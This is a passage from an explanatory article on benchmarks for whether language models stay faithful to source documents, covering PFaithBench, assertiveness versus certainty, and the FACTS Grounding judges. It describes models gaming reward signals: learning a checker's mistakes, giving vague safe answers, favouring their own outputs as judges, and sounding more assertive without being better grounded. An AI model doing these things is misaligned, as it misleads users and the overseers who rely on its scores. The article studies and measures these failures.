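Evaluators can also keep the question fixed and change the source. Suppose a user asks how far blood pressure fell in a drug trial. A faithful model answers "4 mmHg" when it has the original report, answers "9 mmHg" when evaluators have changed the 4 to a 9, and abstains when they have deleted the figure.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built the PFaithBench benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. Each of its 3,344 items has a question and two nearly identical passages, one with the answer and one without the key information. For multi-step questions, they replaced one necessary fact with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model removed the key information or made it vague, and two postgraduate students rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the results. Some passages contain a false answer, to test whether a model follows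 the passage when it contradicts the model's own knowledge.

A judge model sorts each response into right, wrong or abstaining. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers when given the evidence and abstains when not. Strict accuracy also requires the answer to be right. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest average scores on both measures when it reasoned before answering, with 74.7% decision accuracy and 64.4% strict accuracy.

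Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, counting a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. They report that 35 of them answered when the evidence was insufficient more often than they abstained when it was sufficient, although the averages in their table give 34. Of the twelve models tested in both modes, ten answered more of the questions they should have declined when they reasoned first. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, answered 27.9% of these questions without reasoning and 56.6% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training that rewards only correct answers may be responsible.

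The models sometimes gave the right answer even though the passage no longer contained it. Zhang and colleagues call this internal knowledge leakage, and it increased with size in most model families. An ordinary accuracy test would count these answers as successes.

Changing the facts in the passage also had a large effect. Gemma-4-31B got 85.5% of questions right when the passage contained the real answer and 42.1% on the same questions when that answer was altered. No model scored above 54.3% with altered passages. Part of many models' success on ordinary passages therefore probably comes from what they already know.

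Using the same questions with and without the evidence matters. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to answer or abstain, and varied where the examples to answer and the examples to abstain on came from. In the table, "answers" is the share of questions the model got right with the evidence, and "abstains" is the share it declined to answer without the evidence.

| Training examples | Multi-step: answers | Abstains | Strict accuracy | Single-step: answers | Abstains | Strict accuracy |
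|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 73.8% | 43.4% | 30.0% | 73.4% | 54.6% | 39.5% |
| Answerable multi-step, unanswerable single-step | 81.8% | 36.6% | 27.4% | 32.3% | 98.6% | 31.5% |
| Unanswerable multi-step, answerable single-step | 0.0% | 96.7% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 16.8% | 14.7% |
| Both passages for every question | 76.4% | 81.9% | 61.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

A test that takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different datasets could easily reward a model for telling the datasets apart. For example, the model in the second row would score 82% on answerable multi-step questions and 99% on unanswerable single-step ones, even though it had mostly learned to distinguish the two kinds of question and its strict accuracy is lower than before training.

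The strict score adds little information when both rates come from the same questions. In every row, it is within three points of the product of the "answers" and "abstains" rates. A developer can therefore report the two rates instead, which also show whether the model answers too often or too rarely.

PFaithBench grades only the main answer and the model's decision to give one. The scores don't depend on how firmly the model words its answer. A model could also pass a pair while surrounding "4 mmHg" with invented details.

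### Comparing the wording with the model's confidence

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model writes more firmly when it is more certain. They had GPT-4 judge political statements true or false, explain each verdict, and give a number for its uncertainty. They then adjusted those numbers to fit how often the model was right on a separate set of statements. They call the result internal certainty, though it comes from a number the model wrote rather than a measurement inside the network.

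GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 800 texts that people had rated for assertiveness, scored how assertive the wording was. On the main set of political statements, certainty and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.3.

To check their scoring, the researchers had 467 people in the United States rate the assertiveness of explanations. The paper reports a correlation of 0.064 between certainty and predicted assertiveness in this smaller set, though its table gives 0.054. The researchers had added a less assertive and a more assertive rewording of each explanation. The model's certainty was the same for all three versions, so the rewording itself weakened the correlation. Among the versions of medium assertiveness, which were presumably the originals, the correlation was 0.14. The link was weak either way, but 0.3 is the better estimate for the model's unaltered explanations.

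The survey's results for the scoring tool were more encouraging, as its predictions correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings. In a March 2025 follow-up, a fine-tuned open model, Llama-3.2-11B, predicted assertiveness in unfamiliar kinds of text better than GPT-4o had, so developers can run such a test without a commercial model.

A correlation compares only the order of the answers, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model assigns certainties of 30%, 50% and 70% to three answers, but readers would infer 80%, 90% and 100% from the wording. The correlation is perfect, even though every answer sounds 30 to 50 percentage points too certain. An evaluator should also report the average gap between the model's certainty and the certainty readers infer.

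Comparing a model's stated confidence with how firmly it words its claims could test whether models trained with rewards such as RLCR also learn to hedge their sentences. For answers drawn from documents, the model would have to state its confidence that the document supports the claim, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues' study used confidence that the claim is true. A model that is certain of a mistaken claim still passes this test if it words the claim firmly.

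### Judges from outside the training run

All these methods need a checker, human or automated, to decide which answers are supported. If the same checker supplies the training reward and the final score, the policy may have learned the checker's mistakes. Pham and colleagues avoided this by evaluating their Qwen and Llama policies with a Gemma model and with people.

FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark from Google, combines judges from several companies. As Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe it, each of 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. Judging has two stages:

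1. The judges decide whether the response adequately addresses the request. "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails if the user asked for the main reasons revenue fell.
2. Each judge decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole response.

The final score is the share of responses that pass both stages, averaged over the judges. The first stage blocks vague, safe answers that can earn a high faithfulness reward. This stage was lenient in the original version, where a response failed only if all three judges rejected it. Failing those responses lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%.

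The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher than other models' responses, which is one reason for using several judges. Jacovi and colleagues also compared the judges with human labels and found that, even with the best of seven sets of instructions for each judge, the judges accepted 32% to 56% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded. For GPT-4o, that rate ranged from 18% to 98% depending on the instructions.

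Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts for the second version but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The second column of the table gives a separate score for factual questions that models had to answer from memory.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
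| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Knowing more facts and staying within a document are different skills. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored about the same on recalling facts, but GPT-5 scored almost twice as high on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor when answering from memory, but five points lower on grounding. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) ranked the models by their average score on four tests, which put Gemini 3 Pro first with 68.8%. It came fourth on grounding, which is the score a reader would need when choosing a model to summarize contracts. The latest ranking, from a March 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko, put GPT-5.2 first on grounding with 76.17%.

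Does 74.2% mean that a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses were ungrounded? Probably not, because the newer judges make many mistakes too. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses with human labels, and their published accuracy figures imply the following:

| Judge | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
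| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |

If these rates held for every model, a model whose responses were always grounded would score about 78%, and one whose responses were never grounded would score about 42%. The best models might then be close to the highest score these judges can give. The rates can't hold exactly for every model, since o3 and o4-mini scored below 42%. Some models' mistakes may be easier to spot, and the first stage also removes some responses. Even so, the percentages are safer to use for ranking models than for estimating how often a model makes claims its document doesn't support.

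Scores from different judges aren't comparable either. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects developers' own figures, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently under the original judges. That is almost 14 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on the same prompts in the second version. The preview may have differed from the released model, but the change of judges could easily explain a gap that large.

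Judges from different companies can also make the same mistake, such as treating common medical knowledge as though the document contained it. Adding more judges of the same kind won't fix this, but human labels on a sample of responses can reveal it if the labelers have enough time to read the source.

None of these judges measures how convincing a response is to an ordinary reader. To measure this, evaluators need people to judge answers under realistic conditions, without knowing which ones are wrong. The share of wrong answers these people approve is their false-positive rate. The problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed up in this rate. The method works only where evaluators already know the right answers, so it can't be used for open-ended requests for advice.

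### A minimal before-and-after test

A developer can combine these methods into a fairly small test of whether training improved grounding. The test uses a few hundred questions not used in training, each with two versions of its source, one with the key evidence and one without. The models from before and after training answer every question under the same settings, and the evaluators shuffle the answers so that nobody knows which model wrote them.

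One group of people marks every claim as supported or unsupported, with access to the sources and plenty of time. A checker that was not used in training can do most of this work if people verify a sample of its judgments for each model. Software counts the supported claims per answer, the copied words and the refusals, because a model can lower its error rate by saying less. The developer also records how often each model answers correctly when given the evidence and how often it abstains when the evidence is missing.

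A second group sees only the questions and answers, and approves or rejects each answer in about the time a real user would spend. The evaluators then rewrite all the answers in equally firm language, without changing the claims, and show them to new readers.

The table applies the invented approval rates from the rewording example to two hypothetical models, one that learned to give more supported answers and one that only learned to sound more confident. For simplicity, each answer counts as either supported or unsupported.

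| Measurement | Before training | Better grounded | Only more assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported answers | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Assertive answers | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Readers approve | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Readers approve of unsupported answers | 45% | 45% | 57% |
| Readers approve after firm rewriting | 78% | 84% | 78% |

The model that only became more assertive has the highest approval rate. Its advantage disappears when all the answers have the same tone, and more readers than before believe its unsupported answers.

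With 200 questions, a rise in supported answers from 60% to 80% would be well outside the margin of error. The change in false approvals is harder to detect because only about 80 of each model's 200 answers would be unsupported. With one reader per answer, the developer would need about 130 unsupported answers per model, or about 330 questions, for a 12-point rise to exceed the margin of error. Repeating the training run also matters, because even a large sample of answers from one run isn't enough to measure how much results vary between runs.
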